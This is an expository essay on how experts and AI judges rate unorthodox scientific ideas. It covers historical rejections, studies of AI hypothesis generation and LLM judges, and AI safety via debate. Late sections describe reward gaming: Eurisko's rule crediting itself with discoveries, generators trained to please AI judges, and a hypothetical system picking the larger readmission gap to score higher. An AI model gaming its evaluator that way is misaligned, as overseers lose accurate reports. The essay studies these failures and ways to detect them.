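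They also disliked the form of the answer. They expected a test that anyone could apply to an equation's coefficients, but Galois gave a condition on how the unknown roots relate to one another. This change in how the problem was framed turned out to be the most valuable part of the memoir. Galois died after a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville filled in gaps in the manuscript and published it in 1846, and others developed its ideas into a central part of algebra.

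The main problem was clarity, and the referees were right about that. With much more time, they could have found what Liouville found. They seem to have misjudged the work's importance because they compared it with the answer they had expected.

Ignaz Semmelweis had much clearer evidence. Vienna's general hospital had two maternity clinics, and between 1841 and 1846 about 10% of mothers died in the one that trained medical students, compared with about 4% in the one that trained midwives. The medical students, unlike the midwives, came to the ward after dissecting corpses. In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died from an infected scalpel wound, with signs like those of the dying mothers. Semmelweis then made staff and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic.

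Doctors at the time could have known these figures and noticed that bad air or an epidemic should have affected both clinics. But Semmelweis couldn't say what the students carried on their hands, or how so little of it could kill. He also delayed a full account until 1861 and insisted that decaying organic matter caused every case, which critics found easy to doubt. Nobody disputed that saving mothers mattered, so the argument was about whether Semmelweis was right. He died in 1865, and most doctors came round only later, after Louis Pasteur, Joseph Lister and others had established that germs cause infection. But a sceptical doctor could have tried the chlorine solution on one ward without knowing the mechanism, and this would have taken little money or effort.

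Critics of the meteorologist Alfred Wegener had a better case. From 1912 Wegener argued that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and they share rock formations and fossils of animals that could hardly have crossed an ocean. Wegener suggested that tidal forces and a force from the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also cited measurements that put Greenland's movement at metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres.

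The dispute was about the correctness of two claims, that the continents move and that these forces move them. The critics were right to reject the second. A reviewer in the 1920s could have scored the claims separately and treated the first as unexplained rather than refuted. Geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, when magnetic stripes in the rocks of the ocean floor showed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

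In 1982 Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots indicated a crystal, but textbooks defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and no such arrangement can have tenfold symmetry. The head of Shechtman's research group asked him to leave, and the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected the first paper on the finding. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the most famous opponent, argued that several ordinary crystals had grown together and produced a misleading pattern.

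This objection deserved a test, and Shechtman had already looked for such crystals and found none. Reviewers could also have known that mathematicians in the 1970s had found orderly tilings that never repeat. Nobody had good reason to doubt the measurement, which other laboratories soon reproduced, so the dispute concerned its interpretation and the definition of a crystal. From 1987, larger specimens that researchers could study with X-rays persuaded most of the remaining doubters. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Pauling never accepted the new materials, which are now called quasicrystals.

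### Three ideas that deserved rejection

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which observers detected as a slight brightening of a faint light. Many other scientists said they saw it too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory the next year. According to the Center for Inquiry (1993), Blondlot claimed to locate the rays to a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam came from a slit two millimetres wide. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, and Blondlot kept getting the same readings. Wood's report in *Nature* discredited N-rays.

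Belief in polywater lasted longer. In the 1960s the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensing in very thin tubes turned into a syrupy substance with a much higher boiling point. Laboratories in several countries confirmed the finding, but they had all studied tiny, contaminated samples. Denis Rousseau found that human sweat had an infrared spectrum very similar to polywater's, and Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

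In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures. Hook points out that cold fusion received immense attention, although people sometimes say scientists dismissed it without a hearing. Nearly everyone who tried to reproduce it failed, and most of those who had reported success later retracted. Fleischmann and Pons had also published too few details for others to know exactly what to repeat. A small group of supporters has carried on since, mostly outside the mainstream journals.

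### Testing Langmuir's signs

The chemist Irving Langmuir used the term "pathological science" for episodes like N-rays, in which honest researchers fool themselves. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk, describes one he exposed himself. In 1929, Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia University, reported that alpha particles captured electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. A change of a hundredth of a volt was supposed to destroy the effect, which Barnes measured by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room.

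Langmuir asked the assistant who controlled the voltage to change it without telling Barnes. From then on, the counts had nothing to do with the voltage, and about half of twelve readings were wrong. Barnes at once blamed gas in the tube. Davis was "simply dumbfounded" but presented the results to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. Two years later, he and Barnes reported that they couldn't reproduce them.

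Langmuir listed six signs of pathological science. The sixth is that support grows to about half the field and then falls to none, which nobody can see until it is too late to be useful. *The Six Symptoms of Pathological Science* (2012) notes that hundreds of researchers treated one of Langmuir's examples, the Allison effect, as good science for over a decade. The table applies the other five signs to the six cases that rest on observation. Several entries are debatable.

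| Sign | N-rays | Polywater | Cold fusion | Semmelweis | Wegener | Shechtman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is barely detectable, and its strength hardly matters | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No |
| The effect is close to the limit of detection | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Supporters claim extraordinary accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| The theory is contrary to experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
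| Supporters answer criticism with improvised excuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Langmuir's signs describe N-rays perfectly, as expected, since he had N-rays in mind. Smoot's *Pathological Science*, a page for a university physics course, suggests that cold fusion would serve equally well as the textbook case, but cold fusion fits the signs less closely. One sign, a theory contrary to experience, doesn't help tell the groups apart, because any idea that overturns accepted knowledge will look like that at first. Semmelweis's case also matches two of the signs. He blamed traces of matter that nobody could see, and when a mother fell ill without any outside source, he said that decaying matter had formed in her own body.

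The second sign works best. Anyone could count the deaths in Vienna or see the spots in Shechtman's pattern, whereas it was mainly people who expected N-rays who reported seeing them. But these are only six cases with known outcomes, so they can't show how often the sign would mislead an overseer who didn't know the outcome.

Wood and Langmuir learned more by changing the experiment without telling the observer than they could have from a checklist. Similarly, if doctors at the hospital have to judge which readmissions were avoidable, the managers should hide from them how many times each patient's responsible doctor changed.

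### Whether old scientists have to die first

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck was right, an overseer should expect experienced reviewers to reject good ideas however strong the evidence, and should prefer young reviewers.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 by looking at British scientists who had to decide whether to accept evolution in the decade after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Hektoen International describes their study as covering 78 scientists' written opinions and finding that age had no influence on acceptance, while other accounts report that age was a minor factor. Both accounts give age much less influence than Planck claimed. Another study found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics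 sooner than younger ones.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found something closer to Planck's picture. The study identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared 3,076 small fields where those scientists had worked with matched fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The extra papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

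Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The eminent scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, although surviving collaborators with influence over funding or publication could still limit newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small.

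The two results are compatible, because Hull and colleagues studied whether scientists change their minds and Azoulay and colleagues studied who publishes. Neither study measured how often experts wrongly reject an idea. If outsiders stay away from a field while its leader is alive, some good ideas never reach a reviewer, so a count of rejections would miss them.

### The ideas that nobody remembers

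Wegener is famous because the continents do move. Experts also rejected other theories of the Earth proposed around the same time, but hardly anyone writes about the ones that were wrong. Anyone who judges experts by well-known rejections is therefore using a sample selected for the experts' mistakes.

Campanario's collection has this bias by design, since every scientist in it won a Nobel Prize. According to Thomson Reuters' *Identifying Nobel Laureates* (2009), 537 people had won one of the three science prizes by that year. Campanario's two lists contain 24 to 43 people, depending on how much they overlap, which is 4% to 8% of the total. The real share who met resistance could be much higher, because many laureates left no account of it. Campanario acknowledges that the sample is not systematic and that the results don't apply to all laureates. Even a perfect count would show only how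 often experts resisted work that later won a prize, not how often the work they resisted was good.

Experts must also have rejected some right ideas that nobody later recovered. If Liouville had never opened Galois's manuscript, historians might know Galois only as a young man whose paper the Academy found unclear. These lost ideas make experts look better than they were, and the forgotten wrong ideas that they rightly rejected make them look worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so an overseer can't use the historical cases to calculate a rate of wrongful rejection.

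### What a rejection is worth

Suppose that 2% of unorthodox proposals are right, and that experts reject 60% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. All three rates are invented. Out of 10,000 proposals, the results would be:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 120 | 9,310 | 9,430 | 1.3% |
| Accepted | 80 | 490 | 570 | 14% |
| All proposals | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

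These experts reject most of the right ideas, yet almost 99% of their rejections are correct, because they reject 9,310 wrong ideas and only 120 right ones. A critic could fill a book with those 120 mistakes, but an overseer with a rejected proposal needs to know what share of rejected ideas are right, which here is just over 1%.

A rejected proposal is probably wrong mainly because only 2% of all proposals are right. Rejection lowers the chance that a proposal is right only to 1.3%, because these experts reject nearly everything. Acceptance is much stronger evidence and raises the chance to 14%, though most accepted proposals are still wrong.

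If *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *m* the share of right ones that experts reject and *c* the share of wrong ones that they reject, the chance that a rejected proposal is right is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 20% of the proposals were right and the experts were just as good at judging them, 14% of rejected proposals and 67% of accepted ones would be right.

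Nobody knows the real values. The share of proposals that are right depends on what counts as unorthodox and on who makes the proposals. An AI system whose proposals have passed a hidden test should be right more often than one that generates thousands and submits the most persuasive. The share of wrong ideas that experts reject is perhaps the easiest to estimate, because other researchers can try to reproduce both the claims that experts accepted and the ones they turned down. The share of right ideas that experts reject is the hardest, because it includes every right idea that they rejected and nobody revived. Studies of peer review don't measure it, because they mostly follow the work that reviewers accepted.

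The hospital's managers can still work out what the panel's decision would mean under different assumptions. They began with an estimated 10% chance that the rota would work. If the panel is like the invented experts, who reject 60% of right ideas, a rejection lowers that chance to about 7%, and an acceptance would have raised it to 47%. The head of the research fund, who would give up only below 3%, should then carry on despite the rejection. But if the panel rejects only 20% of right ideas, its rejection lowers the chance to about 2%, and the head of the fund should stop. So the decision could depend on the share of right ideas the panel rejects, which is the number the managers know least about.

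## Ask scientists and AI models to rate the idea

The hospital's managers don't know what share of good ideas their panel would reject. They could ask for more opinions on the rota from other scientists or from an AI judge, a model that scores or compares proposals. It can score thousands of proposals in the time a panel takes to discuss one. But more ratings help only if highly rated ideas tend to turn out better.

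### What scientists are willing to pursue

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scientists rate AI systems' ideas. It started with 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, along with some background. Then 26 AI models proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzles, without seeing the papers' own.

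Each paper's authors received five of the AI hypotheses and rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. In total, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

People had posed all of these puzzles, so the study shows how scientists judge new answers to their own questions, not how they would react to an AI system that told them to ask a different question.

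The scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. If a scientist gave two hypotheses the same ratings, except that one got an extra point for probability, that one's willingness score was 0.31 points higher. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. A hypothesis therefore needed about two and a half extra points for novelty to make up for a probability rating one point lower.

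Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists avoid risk. That may be true, but the pattern could also be sensible. The value of pursuing an idea depends directly on its chance of success, but novelty matters only if it increases the gain. The survey had no question about how much anyone would gain if the hypothesis were true, so it can't show whether scientists would take a bigger risk for a more important answer.

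The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these more feasible and more probable, though less novel, and were more willing to pursue them even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for those ratings. Resemblance may be a sign of quality here, since the scientists knew the subject and often had preliminary results. But the same preference would count against most unposed problems. The hospital's forecasting analysts would probably be less willing to work on rotas than on a better forecast, whatever the merits of each.

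Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Willingness was only 0.16 points lower among the most cited scientists in a field than among the least cited. When Bao and colleagues let the effect vary between fields, the gap was about half a point in the social sciences but only 0.06 to 0.12 points in biology, chemistry and medicine. Outside the social sciences, this gap gives an overseer little reason to leave senior scientists off a panel.

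An overseer can avoid some of these effects by asking "Should somebody with the right skills work on this?" instead of "Would you work on this?", which is partly a question about the scientist's own skills, equipment and plans.

The study also found that every AI model hypothesized that an expected effect was absent less often than the papers' authors did. The authors did so in about 0.8% of the papers, and in 90.6% of those cases no model did. The hospital's managers should ask the system to make the best case that changes of doctor have no effect on readmissions, because it probably won't do so unprompted.

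### Whether good ratings predict good results

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas and an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas.

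The same team then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), they randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten for the same ideas before and after this work.

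| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Their scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that is much less likely to be due to chance.

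Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that worked only in narrow conditions. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether somebody had already had the idea. Reviewers of the finished papers may have recognised similar work more easily, or disappointing results may have lowered all their scores. Either way, an overseer shouldn't assume that a novelty score measures only novelty.

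Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored best beforehand scored best afterwards. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first scores predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. Across the four measures, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ideas, and from −0.32 (for excitement) to 0.17 for the AI ideas.

Early ratings may still be useful despite these figures. With 24 AI ideas, a correlation would have to be above about 0.4 to stand out clearly from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate one. The study also covered only ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. But nobody has shown that early ratings of AI ideas predict results well. The managers would probably learn more about the rota from a few weeks' work on existing records than from another set of scores.

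### Changing ratings and copied ideas

Scientists don't always agree with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same in both surveys.

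When researchers scored the same idea twice, the reliability of their overall scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times. One researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before anyone could be confident the change was more than noise.

The evidence that standards drifted in one direction is weak, despite the paper's title. The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably either.

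Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI judge to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second survey. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the unchanged idea had gained even more, and they concluded that the improvement disappeared once they corrected for drift. The corrected change was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible.

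Including an unchanged idea in each round of ratings is an easy precaution. If the hospital's panel rates the rota in March and again in June, it should also rate the telephone calls both times. If both scores rise by a point, the increase doesn't strengthen the case for the rota.

A reviewer can also give a high novelty score to an idea that somebody has already published. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the methods of existing work step by step or borrowed heavily from it. The documents didn't credit their sources, and plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

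The experts had instructions to look for similarities, so they may have found more than other reviewers would. But an overseer should want at least one reviewer to look for them, by finding the closest earlier work and comparing it with the proposal step by step. For the rota, that reviewer would also search for terms such as "handover" and "continuity of care".

### AI models as judges

Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same instructions and rating scales as the scientists. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so each judge's ratings accounted for at most about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

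The main problem was that the judges gave nearly every idea a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

The judges also gave AI hypotheses higher novelty scores than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 against 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 against 4.36. No humans compared the two groups blind, so the study can't show that the judges were wrong.

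A smaller study by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, used newer models and compared human and AI plans for eight projects whose goals people had set. A researcher and three AI systems separately wrote a one-page plan for each project. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of five and the AI plans 3.51. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones.

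The scoring guide may explain part of this difference. Under the guide, plans earned marks for listing tools precisely and for addressing risks. The AI reviewers said that long lists of tools and standard paragraphs on risk were signs that an AI had written a plan. The AI reviewers may have applied the guide literally, while the human reviewers gave such passages less credit. An overseer who uses an AI judge should check whether a proposal can earn marks by mentioning something without doing it well.

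An AI judge's comments may be more useful than its score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that when models judged novelty, their written reasons closely matched people's, but their scores differed considerably. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the score is right. An overseer can still check any facts in the explanation, such as the title of an earlier paper.

### Judging the question itself

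The studies so far mostly concern answers or plans. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) come closer to the overseer's problem by testing judgments of research questions. Their test set, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions they reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer science papers. They gave AI models the earlier work that had influenced each paper and asked for five new questions.

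For 50 cases, two experts compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the question the paper's authors had pursued. They judged which question was less obvious, without knowing where either came from. Two AI judges made the same comparison.

| Judge | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
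| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Differences in writing style probably don't explain the disagreement, because an AI model also worded the authors' questions. The design favoured GPT-5.5, which had five attempts to beat a single question. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them with random errors, one of the five would come top about 83% of the time. So Gemini's 82% doesn't prove a bias towards AI questions. But the experts mostly preferred the authors' question to the best of the five, and the AI judges missed that difference in quality.

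The experts said many of the AI questions were too narrow, for instance because they stayed close to one earlier paper or dataset. When asked directly about narrowness, the AI judges found the authors' questions less narrow in 82% and 90% of cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues concluded that narrowness is closely related to what experts mean by an obvious question.

The evidence for that link is weak. The judges' choices on narrowness matched the first expert's choices on obviousness 72% and 76% of the time. But both the judges and this expert usually chose the authors' question, so they would have matched about 66% and 71% of the time by chance. The judges matched the second expert no more often than expected by chance.

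In a more worrying experiment, Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictions from the instructions for generating questions. The new questions were broader, and Gemini's average score for their originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of three. At the hospital, an AI judge like this might prefer "Does adding the number of doctors improve last year's forecast?" to "How should hospitals schedule changes of doctor?", although the second question could matter much more.

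Bao and colleagues tested several simpler measures of novelty, including the share of unfamiliar word sequences in a hypothesis, the distance in meaning between the hypothesis and its background, and how surprising a language model found the text. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each measure predicted which one a scientist would call more novel about as well as chance. In RQ-Bench, the authors' questions were closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the AI questions were. Such measures can miss a good new question that uses familiar words, and they can give a high score to text that is unusual because it makes no sense.

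### How to train a judge of importance

Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to make computers recognise interesting ideas. Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics using hand-written rules about what was interesting. One rule directed it towards extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors, which led it to the primes. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept an inequality only if that inequality gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one known graph. Anyone could inspect these rules, but somebody had to write them in advance.

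A more recent approach learns from examples. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers would have more citations. The training worked as follows:

1. They took 2.1 million preprints from before 2025 and formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations.
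2. They labelled the paper with more citations as the better one.
3. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, wrote out some reasoning and chose one. It did this several times for each pair.
4. Each correct choice earned a reward of 1, and each wrong choice earned 0.
5. The training made the reasoning and choices that earned more than the group's average more likely in future, and made the others less likely.

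This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying model answers. The size of the adjustment in the last step depends on

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model chooses correctly in two of eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct choice on a hard pair has a large effect, while a pair the model always gets right has none. Other terms limit how much the model changes at once.

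Tong and colleagues tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better-cited paper both times. The table shows the accuracy of their best model, which has about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
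| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The model also improved when Tong and colleagues matched the papers by author and institution, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise famous names. But much of the ability was there before the training. GPT-5.4, a larger general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The pairs were also easier to judge than many real decisions, because the two papers in each pair had clearly different numbers of citations.

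Overseers can also train a model to judge ideas using experts' ratings. Bao and colleagues did this with their survey, and their biology model predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time. They note that human reviewers agree on which of two conference papers is better 61% of the time, but that is a different task, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges better than people. The model also learned scientists' current tastes, including any preference for familiar ideas.

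### Questions that have no community yet

A citation shows that a later author found a paper useful, or at least worth mentioning. But a paper's citation count also depends on how many people work on its subject. Everyone who builds forecasts of readmissions might cite a paper on forecasting them, while a paper on rotas and readmissions would have few readers at first. Matching papers by field removes some of the advantage of popular subjects, but a paper on a question outside any existing field has no obvious match.

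Citations also come late for some of the best work, as Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found for highly novel papers. The 2025 papers in Tong and colleagues' test had little time to gather citations, so the test can't show whether Scientific Judge would recognise a paper whose citations come late. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that early citations can miss papers that later become influential.

The training data also leaves out questions that nobody pursued, however good they were, and benefits that never appear in a paper. If 50 hospitals changed their rotas and fewer patients returned, few of those hospitals would publish anything.

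Researchers could test a judge on papers that opened new fields, using citations gathered over several decades. But a current model has already read about which of those papers became famous. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before the papers appeared.

Even in an established field, an average can hide disagreement about what matters. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum computing researchers to choose between pairs of proposals, and some made opposite choices about the same pairs. A general judge predicted 68.0% of the choices, with confident choices counting for more, and adapting it to each researcher raised this only to 69.3%. With ten test pairs per researcher, that gain is equivalent to about one more correct prediction in total, so the study doesn't show how well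 a model can learn one person's taste. But a judge with a single scale of importance can't reflect both sides of such a disagreement. For example, it would need to give the rota different scores for the hospital's manager and the head of the research fund.

### Training a system to please the judge

Once an AI judge exists, developers can use it to train a system that generates ideas. Tong and colleagues gave a model a well-cited paper and had it write a group of follow-up ideas. A small version of Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was

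number of ideas it beat / number of other ideas in the group

For example, an idea that beat six of the seven others scored 0.86. Training then made the model more likely to produce ideas like the winners, using the same adjustment as before.

Three other AI models compared the trained system's ideas with those it produced before training. A majority preferred the trained system's idea 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on papers published after the training period. But when Tong and colleagues used a judge that had never learned from citations, the resulting system still won 73.0% of the time. An even contest would give 50%, so almost three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations.

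No human experts rated these ideas, and nobody carried them out. The results therefore don't show whether the system learned to propose more important research or to write what AI judges like.

Scores become less trustworthy when people use them to pick winners. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with experts' ratings, the highest Bao and colleagues found, and both follow a bell curve. The table shows what to expect, in standard deviations above the average idea, when an overseer takes the judge's favourite from a pool of ideas.

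| Ideas in the pool | Judge's score for its favourite | Experts' likely rating of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The judge's favourite is better than average in each case, so the judge is still useful. But the favourite ranks first partly because of the judge's mistakes, and the difference between the two scores grows from about 1.0 to 2.1 as the pool gets larger.

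Training a system on a judge's scores can do more damage than using the scores to pick ideas, because training changes the ideas. If the judge gives higher scores to narrow questions, the system will learn to write narrower ones. The correlation of 0.35 came from ideas that weren't designed to score well with the judge, so it may be lower for ideas that are. In principle, the judge's scores could keep rising while the ideas got worse.

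Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, Lenat's successor to AM. Eurisko could write new rules for itself, and it scored them by the value of what they discovered. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that the rule did nothing but look for valuable discoveries and add its own name to the list of discoverers.

If its judge favours large effects, the hospital's system could learn to report the original six-point gap in readmissions instead of the two-point gap that remained after matching, because the judge would rate the larger gap higher. The reported figure would be accurate, but the managers would understand the problem less well.

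Developers can look for this by keeping some human reviewers out of the training and having them regularly rate a sample of new ideas without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores keep rising and the reviewers' ratings don't, the developers should stop training against that judge. Replacing the human reviewers with another AI judge makes the check weaker, since the two judges may share preferences. An AI system that argues against the proposal might also expose some of the tricks.

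### When to use a rating

AI ratings are most useful when there are too many proposals for people to read. Suppose the hospital's system produces 200 proposals and the managers have time for 20. They could read the 15 that an AI judge scores highest and five drawn at random from the rest. If the random ones are just as good over several rounds, the judge isn't helping and they should stop using it.

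A low rating from a person is worth following up when it comes with a checkable reason. A high rating for an untested proposal should count for less, because the reviewer may have assumed that it would work.

The managers should ignore an AI judge's score if the system trained against that judge or a similar one. They should also give little weight to a judge trained on citations if the proposal matters mainly to people who don't write papers. They shouldn't use an AI judge's scores to choose between an AI proposal and a human one. If the judge gives the AI's rota 4.2 out of five and the nurses' telephone calls 3.2, the whole difference could be the extra point that AI reviewers gave AI plans in the physics study.

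Evidence from the hospital should outweigh all these ratings. If a large enough test based on the date when junior doctors change wards finds no effect, the managers should lower their estimate of the rota's value, even if every scientist and AI judge they asked rated it highly.

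## Have two AI systems argue over the proposal

If an AI judge gives the rota 4.2 out of five, the hospital's managers can do little except accept or ignore the number. A debate would give them arguments to consider. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do, and each has a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out. Researchers have worked out in some detail when this should help, and in 2026 they tested it with both people and AI models as judges, but only on questions that somebody had posed.

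### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

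"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday, with one system proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge initially prefers Bali, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, it loses, because it has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

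The judge in this example only needs to compare two places. If the first system names anything but the best destination, the second can win by naming a better one, so the first should name the best. This is encouraging for unposed problems, because a manager who can't say how important the rota question is might still know whether it matters more than something else.

Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater needs to find only one place where a liar's story conflicts with the facts. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people, using a photograph of a cat or a dog that two debaters could see and the judge couldn't. Each debater could make claims about the photograph and reveal a single pixel to the judge. Suppose the honest debater points to the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass.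 The honest debater can reply that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they ran no formal experiment with people, and they say researchers have to test the claim in each setting.

### What the PSPACE result says

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. Fast here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle the problems in the class NP if one AI system gives it an answer and supporting evidence to check. If two systems debate, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside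 NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can do this. Suppose one system says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. If its two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. The other system points to a half with a wrong figure, and the first must split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can catch the false claim by checking whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes.

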